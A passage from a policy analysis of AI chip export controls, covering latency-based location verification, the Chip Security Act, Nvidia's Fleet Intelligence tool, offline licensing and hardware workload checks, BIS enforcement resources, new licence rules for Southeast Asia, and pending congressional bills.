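Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds over fibre, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. A radio link can be faster than fibre, so the strict limit uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives 1,500 km. The chip is probably much closer, because cable detours, network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign all delay the reply. These delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but never nearer.

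Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum. No part of mainland China is within 1,500 km of Singapore, so a valid reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in mainland China. A server in Hanoi, only about 150 km from the Chinese border, would have to receive the reply within about one millisecond to show the same thing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore proposes landmark servers in or near the main data-centre hubs, together with a firmware update that lets chips answer them automatically.

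A slow reply doesn't show that anyone has moved the chip. A delay of 40 milliseconds fits a chip in Shenzhen, but also one in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, in a warehouse, under repair or in a laboratory that keeps its computers off the internet. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another check, in which systems regularly confirm that they are still together. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group, but the check doesn't show where the group is.

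Even a fast, valid reply proves only that the key was near the server at that moment. The chip could leave the next day, so the checks have to be frequent. The reply also doesn't identify the user, so location verification addresses smuggling but not renting. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, points out that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

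False alarms could swamp a small agency. Say smugglers have diverted 20,000 of a million exported chips. If all the diverted chips fail a weekly check, and 2% of the others fail because of faults or maintenance, there will be 20,000 true alarms and 19,600 false ones. Repeating the check a week later would clear many of the false alarms, and one visit could settle thousands of them if the chips share a site, but the visits would still require inspectors.

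*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only scheme for verifying chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is less than the price of four servers in the Earthmade purchase order.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification for exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 is looser because it requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and lets the Commerce Department choose among several types of mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location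 trackers as possibilities.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text and counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, though Rehman claims no legal expertise. If that reading is right, Commerce could accept a company's signed statement that its chips are where they should be. This is by far the weakest option because smuggling already consists largely of false statements, although a false attestation would give prosecutors another charge. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has described the Act's purpose as tagging every chip that leaves the country. The committee's text allows that but doesn't guarantee it.

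The committee also relaxed the deadlines, according to Rehman.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
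| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them within two years of the assessment | Commerce may require them within two years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, exporters might not need a mechanism until December 2027, and the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. Commerce could move faster than these deadlines. The first requirement covers only techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, so its scope depends largely on what Nvidia can already do by then.

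Rehman's main complaint is that the Act describes inspections as "periodic". Operators who know when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, and the sampling calculation above assumes they can't. The word doesn't forbid surprise visits, so Commerce could still require them in its regulations. Rehman also objects that a register of the location and user of every exported chip is optional.

The reporting rule is stricter than the rest of the bill. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would therefore have to report a chip that stops responding, even without evidence of smuggling. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to create work for about ten more employees at BIS, costing $12 million up to 2031. This estimate seems low if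 even a small share of exported chips failed each check, unless the exporters did most of the investigating.

### "Potentially infeasible", and what Nvidia has released

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him that tracking was feasible. He described its representatives' reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

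Foster has an interest in the bill, so his word alone is weak evidence, but Nvidia had already built most of what he describes. In December 2025 TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* had also reported a successful demonstration on H100s. The association's "untested" is fairer if it means testing at scale against owners who are trying to cheat, because nobody has published a test of that kind.

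Nvidia announced the resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. A data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent sends data on temperature, power, use and faults to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the agent can read data but can't change the server's settings, and that its source code is public so that customers can check what it sends.

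Fleet Intelligence also performs attestation, in which a chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the result with its built-in key. Nvidia's servers compare the measurements with the expected values, daily or on demand. This confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not which AI model it is running. Only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation support attestation in Fleet Intelligence. H100s and H200s, which make up most of the chips known to have been smuggled in 2024, can join the service but can't use attestation.

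On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool infers location from server data and communication delays. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to companies that ignore it.

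The new policy would help most with a company like Megaspeed, whose missing chips Nvidia had to look for by cataloguing machines site by site. It would help less with a front company that is not a cloud provider, or with servers that have passed through several resellers. And even if all 100,000 processors were B300s, they would amount to only 250,000 H100e, a little over 1% of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

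In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion uncovered so far was "a drop in the ocean", according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Tracking would be a good way to test that claim, because it would replace guesses about the detection rate with a count of missing chips.

### Licences that a chip needs to keep working

Tracking can show that a server has reached Shenzhen, but it does not stop the server from working there. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would not disable such a server. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require operators of advanced processors to have a licence and each processor to verify its licence before connecting.

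Researchers have proposed a version called offline licensing, which needs no network connection. In 2024, James Petrie published a design that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. A regulator signs a licence that names one chip and allows it a certain amount of use. The chip's firmware checks the signature and deducts the chip's use from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner loads a new licence, which can be done from a memory stick.

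The design needs three security features. The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, block a return to older versions that lack the licence check, and keep a record of how much of its allowance it has used even when the power is off. Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 probably has all three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), however, judges that the H100's protection against older firmware is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be necessary.

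A smuggled chip would keep working until its licence ran out. If licences lasted 90 days and the theft happened at a random moment, the chip would work for another 45 days on average. Seven-day licences would cut that to three or four days, but a legitimate user such as a hospital would lose its machine within a week if its renewal failed. Either licence length would damage the grey market far more than tracking does, because hardly anyone would pay $3 million for a server that would soon stop working. The regulator would still have to decide which licences to renew, so licensing works best together with a location check or an inspection.

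Offline licensing also gives whoever holds the signing key the power to shut down every chip that depends on it by refusing renewals, and a thief who stole the key could keep smuggled chips running. No major chipmaker appears to have announced an AI accelerator with such a system. Nvidia openly opposes anything like it, and wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

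### Chips that check or limit the workload

A licensed chip in an approved data centre can still run a model with its refusals removed. To stop that, the hardware has to check the workload itself. Of the mechanisms discussed here, only this kind would act as a safety gate on a model.

One approach uses a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single parameter in the file produces a completely different hash. A chip could compute the hash of the weights it has loaded, sign it and report it, or refuse to run a model whose hash is not on an approved list. Retraining an open-weight model changes its hash, so the altered model would no longer match the list. A hospital's harmless version of the same model would not match either until someone had reviewed it and added it to the list, and people make many such versions. A list of forbidden models would be much less of a burden but nearly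 useless, because a trivial change gives a model a new hash. Either check would also not cover how people use a model once it is allowed to run.

Another possibility is to limit how many accelerators can work together, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests where the risks justify it. A cap of a few hundred linked chips would seriously hinder training the largest models. It would hardly affect inference, since eight chips can run a model with a trillion parameters.

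Some proposals put the monitoring equipment outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a method of gathering raw evidence of what a group of chips computes, and describes related designs that tap the network between machines. Network taps have the advantage that a data centre can add them to chips it already owns. However, the paper leaves it to others to decide which workloads are acceptable. It also doesn't try to find undeclared computers, so a group running one server in secret would be outside any such scheme.

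*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) sets out the most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It adds a secure processor that monitors the instructions and data going to the accelerator, and seals the secure processor and accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The secure processor's rules are software, so the parties could agree to change them later without replacing the chip. The rules might, for instance, cap the size of a training run or allow a model to run only with its safeguards attached. The design would be open so that a buyer in another country could check it for hidden functions.

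A working FlexHEG could also carry out location checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding them would take less than a year, but says a strong FlexHEG would make them unnecessary. A chip's location matters much less if the chip follows the agreed rules wherever it is.

All of this depends on the enclosure and the secure processor withstanding an attacker who owns the machine and can spend months trying to break in. The table shows how developed each measure was by late 2026.

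| Measure | What it could establish or prevent | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of exported chips | Who should have each chip | Proposal; optional in the Chip Security Act |
| Delay-based location check | That a chip is not far from a known server | Product, for owners who install it |
| Attestation of the chip and its firmware | That the chip is genuine and unaltered | Product, on Nvidia's two newest generations |
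| Offline licensing | Use of a chip without a current licence | Published design |
| Attestation of the workload | Which model or program ran | Research |
| FlexHEG | Workloads that break agreed rules | Research design; no complete accelerator on sale |

### Tampering, privacy and back doors

Every remote check depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, after which a valid signature would no longer prove that the chip is at the location being checked. They suggest identifying chips by small physical differences instead. Their proof of concept recognised up to 100% of the processors it had seen before, but only in small-scale tests. Physical attacks are slow and need skilled people, so the checks should work better against the diversion of 10,000 chips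 than against a well-equipped group trying to bypass them on eight.

Some critics think the mechanisms would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s that gave officials a way to read people's communications. An AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that the bill explicitly forbids such back doors and that a location check involves no decryption keys.

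The comparison seems weak for delay-based checks, because a chip that signs a random number doesn't reveal its owner's data or accept orders. It is much stronger for licensing, which works because an outsider can make the chip stop. The 2025 version of the Act also ordered a study of further measures, including throttling a chip's functions, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A foreign buyer could therefore reasonably suspect that a location check will be followed by more controls.

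Hoefer argues that smugglers could send location signals through relays or switch them off. Relays are a problem mainly for methods that rely on the chip's own report or its network address. They are less of a problem for methods that estimate distance from signal delay, because a relay makes the delay longer. Smugglers could indeed switch the signals off, so tracking is useful only if someone follows up when a chip stops reporting.

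The privacy risk depends on how much data the system collects. A delay-based check needs only a chip's identity and the time of its reply. Fleet Intelligence also records how heavily each processor is working, and a competitor or a foreign government could learn a lot about a company's plans from that data. A central database of every advanced data centre would also be an attractive target for spies.

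China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as back doors, according to TRT World. Nvidia denies that they could. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, asked whether the Act was a legitimate security policy or an abuse of state power in the name of security. These objections can do little to stop the United States from tracking chips in Malaysia that are not supposed to reach China. They matter more for chips that Washington has licensed for sale in China, since Beijing already has a reason to keep those out.

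Buyers elsewhere may also prefer chips without American checks once Huawei can make enough accelerators to export. They would accept checks more readily if the checks came with a benefit. The findings in the bill's original text, reproduced in ETO Agora's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), suggest that secured chips could qualify for more flexible rules and larger shipments. A sales executive with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its orders approved, but he complained that honest customers there now face a new layer of compliance.

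### The chips already in use

A mechanism in new hardware leaves older chips as they are. How much this matters depends on whether one looks at their share of the world's computing or at their number. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's latest figure for growth is 2.6-fold a year. Suppose that this continues, that every chip sold from the start of 2028 carries a mechanism, and that no older chip does. After t years, the share without one is:

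unequipped share = 1 ÷ 2.6ᵗ

| End of year | World capacity (millions of H100e) | Without a mechanism (millions of H100e) | Unequipped share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 135 | 135 | 100% |
| 2028 | 352 | 135 | 38% |
| 2029 | 914 | 135 | 15% |
| 2030 | 2,376 | 135 | 6% |

The unequipped share falls quickly, but the 135 million H100e remain, enough for almost 17 million deployments the size of one eight-H100 server. Wear and tear would not reduce this stock much by 2030, because chips can last five years or more and 83 million of the 135 million would date from 2027 alone. If the requirement applied a year earlier, the unequipped stock would be 52 million H100e.

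Growth could well slow, and the unequipped share would then fall more slowly. The assumption that every new chip carries a mechanism is also optimistic, because the Chip Security Act covers only chips exported or transferred abroad. If half of new capacity stayed in the United States or came from makers outside American control, the unequipped stock would grow to about 1,260 million H100e by the end of 2030, or 53% of the total.

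Firmware updates could add location checks to many existing chips, since these already contain a key. They would do little for FlexHEG, which needs new hardware. Owners would also have to install the updates, and the owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to do so.

The falling share matters most for the largest training projects, because a developer who had to rely on chips from 2027 would fall steadily behind. The absolute number matters more for someone who wants to run one open-weight model on one server, and requirements on new chips do not reduce that number.

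## Enforcement, licensing and new law

A chip that fails a location check may be in Shenzhen or in a repair shop, so each failure has to be investigated. For American chips, this is mainly the job of BIS, whose investigators also cover aircraft parts, design software and every other export that needs a licence.

### From licence to prosecution

An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, naming the goods, the buyer, the end user and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and then approves the sale, with or without conditions, or refuses it. GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that Commerce give these departments all the relevant information and consult them before changing a licence's conditions, and Commerce agreed. The recommendation suggests that Commerce hadn't always done this.

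BIS reviews some sales with a presumption of denial and others case by case, and which standard applies can depend on the chip's route. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the more lenient review of H200s for China covers only exports from the United States, so a seller must first bring a chip made in Taiwan into the United States. A dealer who wants to re-export the same chip from Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

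Officials also visit buyers, usually after delivery. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 took place before a licence decision. Officers at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that there were 12 such officers in June 2025, so each would have made about 135 checks that year, on goods of every kind.

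BIS can put a company it suspects on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. It added 142 organisations in fiscal 2025. A listing takes less proof than a prosecution but can still be slow. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and listed it in November 2026. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the State Department and two other parts of the government had supported the listing, but only Commerce could carry it out. Smugglers can also register a new company far faster than BIS can list one.

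BIS can fine a company or take away its export privileges, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. Violating the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison (Dennis 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, presented the rise in total penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 to Congress as proof of tougher enforcement (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). But a single $95 million fine on the design-software company Cadence made up 88% of the civil penalties in fiscal 2025, and the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000 each. In 2026, a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, had a similar effect on the total. Neither the Cadence case nor the Applied Materials case concerned AI accelerators. The only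 AI server case Kessler mentioned was the Super Micro indictment, which had not yet led to a penalty.

### Money and people

BIS has grown, but more slowly than successive administrations have requested. The figures below come from CNAS for 2025, the Commerce Department's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

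| Fiscal year | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | $191 million |
| 2026 | $303 million, 830 positions | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million, 1,077 positions | $414.2 million in a Senate committee's bill, not yet law |

Enforcement gets about half of the 2026 funding. Kessler puts its budget at $122 million, with 299 positions, 25 of them abroad. The 2027 request would raise this to $301 million and 669 positions, 65 of them abroad. Kessler told Congress that his officials have more cases and leads than they can handle.

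The trade they police is far larger than their budget. The servers in the Super Micro case alone cost $2.5 billion, about 20 times the annual enforcement budget. The 879,000 AI chips that Commerce approved for China in six months would be worth about $31 billion at the Earthmade price of $35,000 each, or 250 times the budget. Many of those chips never shipped, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

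BIS has fewer people investigating than it has positions. RedState, a partisan outlet relaying a report in The Atlantic, puts the number of special agents at fewer than 200, with about a dozen overseas. Kessler's figure of 25 may include unfilled posts or staff who aren't agents. The Atlantic also reported that three or four agents at a time had been guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor specialists, had left over 18 months. Their loss probably matters more than the guard duty. On 20 November, Commerce's inspector general began reviewing how BIS oversees advanced chips.

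Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports Lutnick's argument that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* quotes his estimate that each agent brings in 3 to 10 times what they cost. The 290 new agents in the request would cost about $152 million, so they would have to bring in about $456 million a year to meet the low end of his estimate, more than all the penalties of 2025. That is possible in a year with a few big settlements. But fines are a poor measure of how many chips the agents stop, because large fines come from companies with large assets in the United States, and a shell company in Kuala Lumpur has none.

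The request would do little to speed up licensing. It includes 38 engineers and technical experts but nothing aimed at the backlog of applications. The administration also wrote it before BIS imposed a licence requirement on five more countries.

### The licence for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, anyone sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has needed a licence. The requirement also covers sales inside these countries. For example, a Malaysian data-centre company that imports 100 servers under licence needs another licence to sell 20 of them to a company in Malaysia.

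Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt when they are the final recipient or user. In exchange, the seller must file a monthly report with BIS. According to the National Law Review, the report includes the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its site in Johor while a nearby Malaysian operator waits for a decision.

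BIS decides applications case by case. It considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. BIS could therefore refuse an honest company a licence because of its government's record. This is hard on the company, but it gives local businesses a reason to press their governments for better controls.

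The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatens governments directly. Countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export system, and BIS could blacklist the companies involved or temporarily bar exports to them. The phrase is broad enough that BIS could treat Singapore's position of leaving enforcement of the American rules to American officials as either tolerance or cooperation.

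### Closing routes or moving them

The licence requirement closes the easiest version of the Malaysian route, because BIS now receives an application before the sale and can visit the site before deciding. But BIS made only 54 such visits worldwide in fiscal 2025, so it may review only the paperwork for most applicants.

Experience since October 2023 suggests that part of the trade will move to countries outside the licence requirement. When BIS extended the requirement to more than forty destinations that month, imports of AI chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which the extension did not cover. Prosecutors date the start of the Super Micro scheme to about the same month. Smugglers would have had good reason to change routes, but the timing doesn't prove that they did, because much of the growth in imports came from lawful demand for data centres.

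Moving again will be harder for large schemes than for small ones. A thousand eight-chip servers draw about 10 megawatts, so an order that size looks odd from a country with few data centres. Japan and Germany have enough data centres to make such an order plausible, but a front company there would risk more attention from the authorities. An order for 27 servers, like one in the Earthmade case, would hardly stand out anywhere.

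BIS can respond by adding countries. A&O Shearman notes that the Commerce Secretary can designate more after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. But BIS has to notice the new route first, and the Super Micro scheme allegedly ran for about two years before anyone was charged.

The exemption for American companies could become a way around the rules. Hao Global was a Texas company, and the US attorney in Houston said it had "virtually no assets or resources". A similar shell company that claimed to be equipping its own site in Malaysia might qualify on paper. The seller's monthly report would at least give investigators more than they had before: the name, the quantity and the date.

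### What Malaysia does itself

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, but it kept no record of the chips coming in. In November 2026 its trade minister announced a plan that would fill that gap by making data centres disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Comparing a site's declared chip count with its power use is more informative than looking at either figure alone. A site that declares 10,000 H100s should have about 1,250 servers, which would draw around 12.5 megawatts when busy. If it uses only 4 megawatts, most of the servers are idle or somewhere else. The gap wouldn't prove smuggling, because idle servers are common in new data centres, but inspectors could use it to decide where to go first. An operator could hide the gap by running other equipment, but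 this would be expensive.

The minister announced this plan just before BIS published its rule. The rule gives Malaysia a strong reason to carry the plan out, because BIS will consider the strength of Malaysia's controls in every licence decision. The rule should also give Washington most of the list of importers that the minister requested on 1 December, with foreign buyers identified in licence applications and American ones in monthly reports. Washington would still have to share this information, and Singapore has complained that it received little American help with its own inquiry.

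### The three bills before Congress

Congress may soon add to BIS's powers and limit its discretion. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one, and negotiators had not released its final text.

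The head of an advocacy group, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass at up to 65%. He gave that estimate before Scott's approval became public, so the chance is presumably higher now. A Brookings scholar quoted in the same report thinks President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military spending. The Korea Times reports that the administration has suggested changes to the bills but has not endorsed them. A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from last year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

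The AI Overwatch Act deals with sales to China. According to Kasanmascheff, the version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January would require Commerce to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences, and Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a sale would usually need two-thirds of both houses. Eastland reports that the Senate bill would instead stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, though Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban. The Senate bill also covers remote access.

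BIS already reviews applications to export Blackwell chips to China with a presumption of denial, because the chips' TPP is above 21,000, the limit for case-by-case review. The ban would therefore change little at first. Its main effect would be to stop a president from reversing the policy as easily as President Trump did for the H200.

Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over matching controls on chipmaking equipment. If that failed, the administration would have to apply American controls to the foreign toolmakers. The Dutch toolmaker ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, which gives the Dutch government a reason not to agree.

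An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version would require them to get American permission instead. The servicing rule could matter as much as the ban on sales, because lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a refusal would affect factories that already have them. One weakness is that Chinese buyers could use the negotiating period to stockpile tools, as they did with high-bandwidth memory in the month before controls on it took effect.

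The Chip Security Act's tracking requirements would add to BIS's work, because the agency would have to follow up companies' reports of missing chips.

### Rewards for informers and duties for sellers

A smuggling scheme needs many people, from the staff who place the orders to the workers who repack the servers. Any of them could report it to BIS, but they have little to gain from it.

CNAS proposes paying people who report smuggling, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for whistleblowers in its own cases. The SEC gives them between 10% and 30% of the penalties that their information leads to. It has paid out $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of between about $7 billion and $22 billion. CNAS estimates that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to a penalty of over $200 million. At the SEC's rates, a penalty of that size would earn the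 informer at least $20 million, far more than a warehouse worker or a shipping clerk could expect from the smugglers.

The government can pay a reward only after it collects the penalty. A shell company with no assets can't pay, however good the evidence, so rewards would work best against manufacturers, distributors and data-centre companies with money in the United States. Informers in China or Malaysia might also face retaliation, and an American agency could do little to protect them. Still, a programme costs little when nobody comes forward, and BIS lacks information from inside schemes. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a programme in April 2025, but it isn't among the three that leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill.

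CNAS also suggests that Congress allow private people to sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as they can under the False Claims Act when someone defrauds the government. This would let a case go ahead when BIS lacks the staff to pursue it. It could also invite speculative suits against companies that made honest mistakes in applying complicated rules.

Another proposal, from CNAS, is for chip companies and their distributors to check customers more thoroughly, demand the same of any distributor they sell to, and report to BIS on what they have done. Passing the duty on matters because Nvidia often doesn't sell to the final user. A server builder or distributor sees the order, delivery address and payment, and can ask whether the customer has enough space and electricity. Prosecutors allege that the main buyer in the Super Micro case could not have housed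 all the servers it bought, which a seller could have discovered by comparing the order with the customer's power supply.

Checks by sellers fail if their own staff are part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in that case. Reports to BIS would help somewhat, because an outside official could compare customers across sellers. CNAS also proposes that foreign owners regularly prove their chips are not in China. The new five-country licence gives BIS a simple way to enforce this, because it could make such proof a condition of every licence for Malaysia without waiting for Congress.

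### Selling weaker chips lawfully

Some argue that the best way to shrink the black market is to compete with it. If Chinese companies can lawfully buy a reasonably good Nvidia chip with a warranty and technical support, fewer of them will pay a smuggler's premium. In a lawful sale, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also knows who the buyer is and can attach conditions. BIS gave a different reason for allowing H200 sales. In its announcement of the January 2026 rule, Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

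The reply is that lawful chips add to the computing power that the rules were meant to deny. Which effect is larger depends on how much smuggling the sales replace:

change in China's computing power = lawful sales − smuggling that those sales replace

An H20 performs about 15% as many operations per second as an H100. Selling H20s therefore reduces the total operations per second available if more than about 15 of every 100 replace a smuggled H100, which is conceivable. But an H20 has more memory bandwidth than an H100, so selling H20s reduces total bandwidth only if each one replaces more than one smuggled H100 on average. Lawful sales of H20s are therefore easier to defend if the aim is to limit training than if it is to limit inference.

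Nvidia couldn't sell the H20 to China from April to July 2025, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of chips in those months. The timing fits the argument that lawful sales reduce smuggling. So does the largest documented burst of smuggling, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say reached China between late April and mid-May. But the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May, which gave smugglers a separate reason to hurry. The most popular chip on the grey market was also the B200, and its buyers might not have settled for an H20 even if Nvidia had been free to sell it.

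The $1 billion doesn't show that smuggling increased, either. It would buy about 29,000 H100s at $35,000 each, whereas Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100e, or an average of 120,000 a quarter. The reported sum therefore covers only part of the smuggling that probably took place in those months, and there is no comparable figure for the months before.

Even if the ban caused all of that smuggling, it probably left China with less computing power. Without the ban, China would have received about 250,000 chips in those months at the 2024 rate of lawful sales, which was about a million a year. If all were H20s, they would have matched about 37,000 H100s in operations per second. The 29,000 smuggled H100s would replace most of those operations but only about a tenth of the memory bandwidth. The difference would be smaller if some of the smuggled chips were newer than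 the H100, or if their total value was well above $1 billion.

The H200 sales of 2026 should have been a better test, because the H200 is nearly as attractive as what smugglers offer. Commerce approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies applied to ship, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But none had arrived by May, and in July Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun, though very few. Nvidia then sold roughly 70,000 H200s for $2.4 billion in the quarter to October before it stopped. If each replaced one smuggled H100, smuggling would have fallen only about 15% from Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

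Asking prices for B300 servers on the Chinese grey market nearly tripled between mid-2026 and November. This is only weak evidence against the argument for lawful sales, because the B300 is much faster than the H200, which makes the H200 an imperfect substitute, and because American investigators were closing smuggling routes at the same time. Beijing also discouraged companies from buying the H200, so the lawful supply was always smaller than the approvals suggest.

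The approvals themselves are better evidence for the reply. Selling all 879,000 approved chips would have given China at least 879,000 H100e. Even if the sales had ended all smuggling, which supplied perhaps 480,000 H100e a year, China would still have gained about 400,000. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, also objected that over 30% of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Commerce replied that its January rule added significant national security requirements.

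Lawful sales might still be worthwhile for someone who cares more about knowing where chips are than about how many China has. Tencent's licensed H200s would be in data centres with a known owner, whereas nobody outside the grey market knows who bought the smuggled ones. But the licences go to large companies, and small buyers who want a server without being asked questions would still go to a dealer in Shenzhen.

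## Agreements between states and the search for hidden data centres

A dealer in Shenzhen who sells a server to an anonymous buyer breaks no Chinese law. Only the Chinese government can change that, and American export controls give it no reason to. Malaysia and Singapore have more reason to help, because Washington can withhold chips from them, but they are still enforcing American policy rather than their own. A rule that closed the gaps between countries would have to offer other governments something they want.

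### Denying chips to a rival and agreeing on common rules

An export control keeps hardware from particular countries and doesn't need their consent. A safety rule for everyone, such as a duty on all large data centres to identify their customers, would work only if those countries agreed to it and enforced it. The two also create different incentives. China is in Country Group D:5 because the United States has an arms embargo against it, and making its AI safer wouldn't get it off that list.

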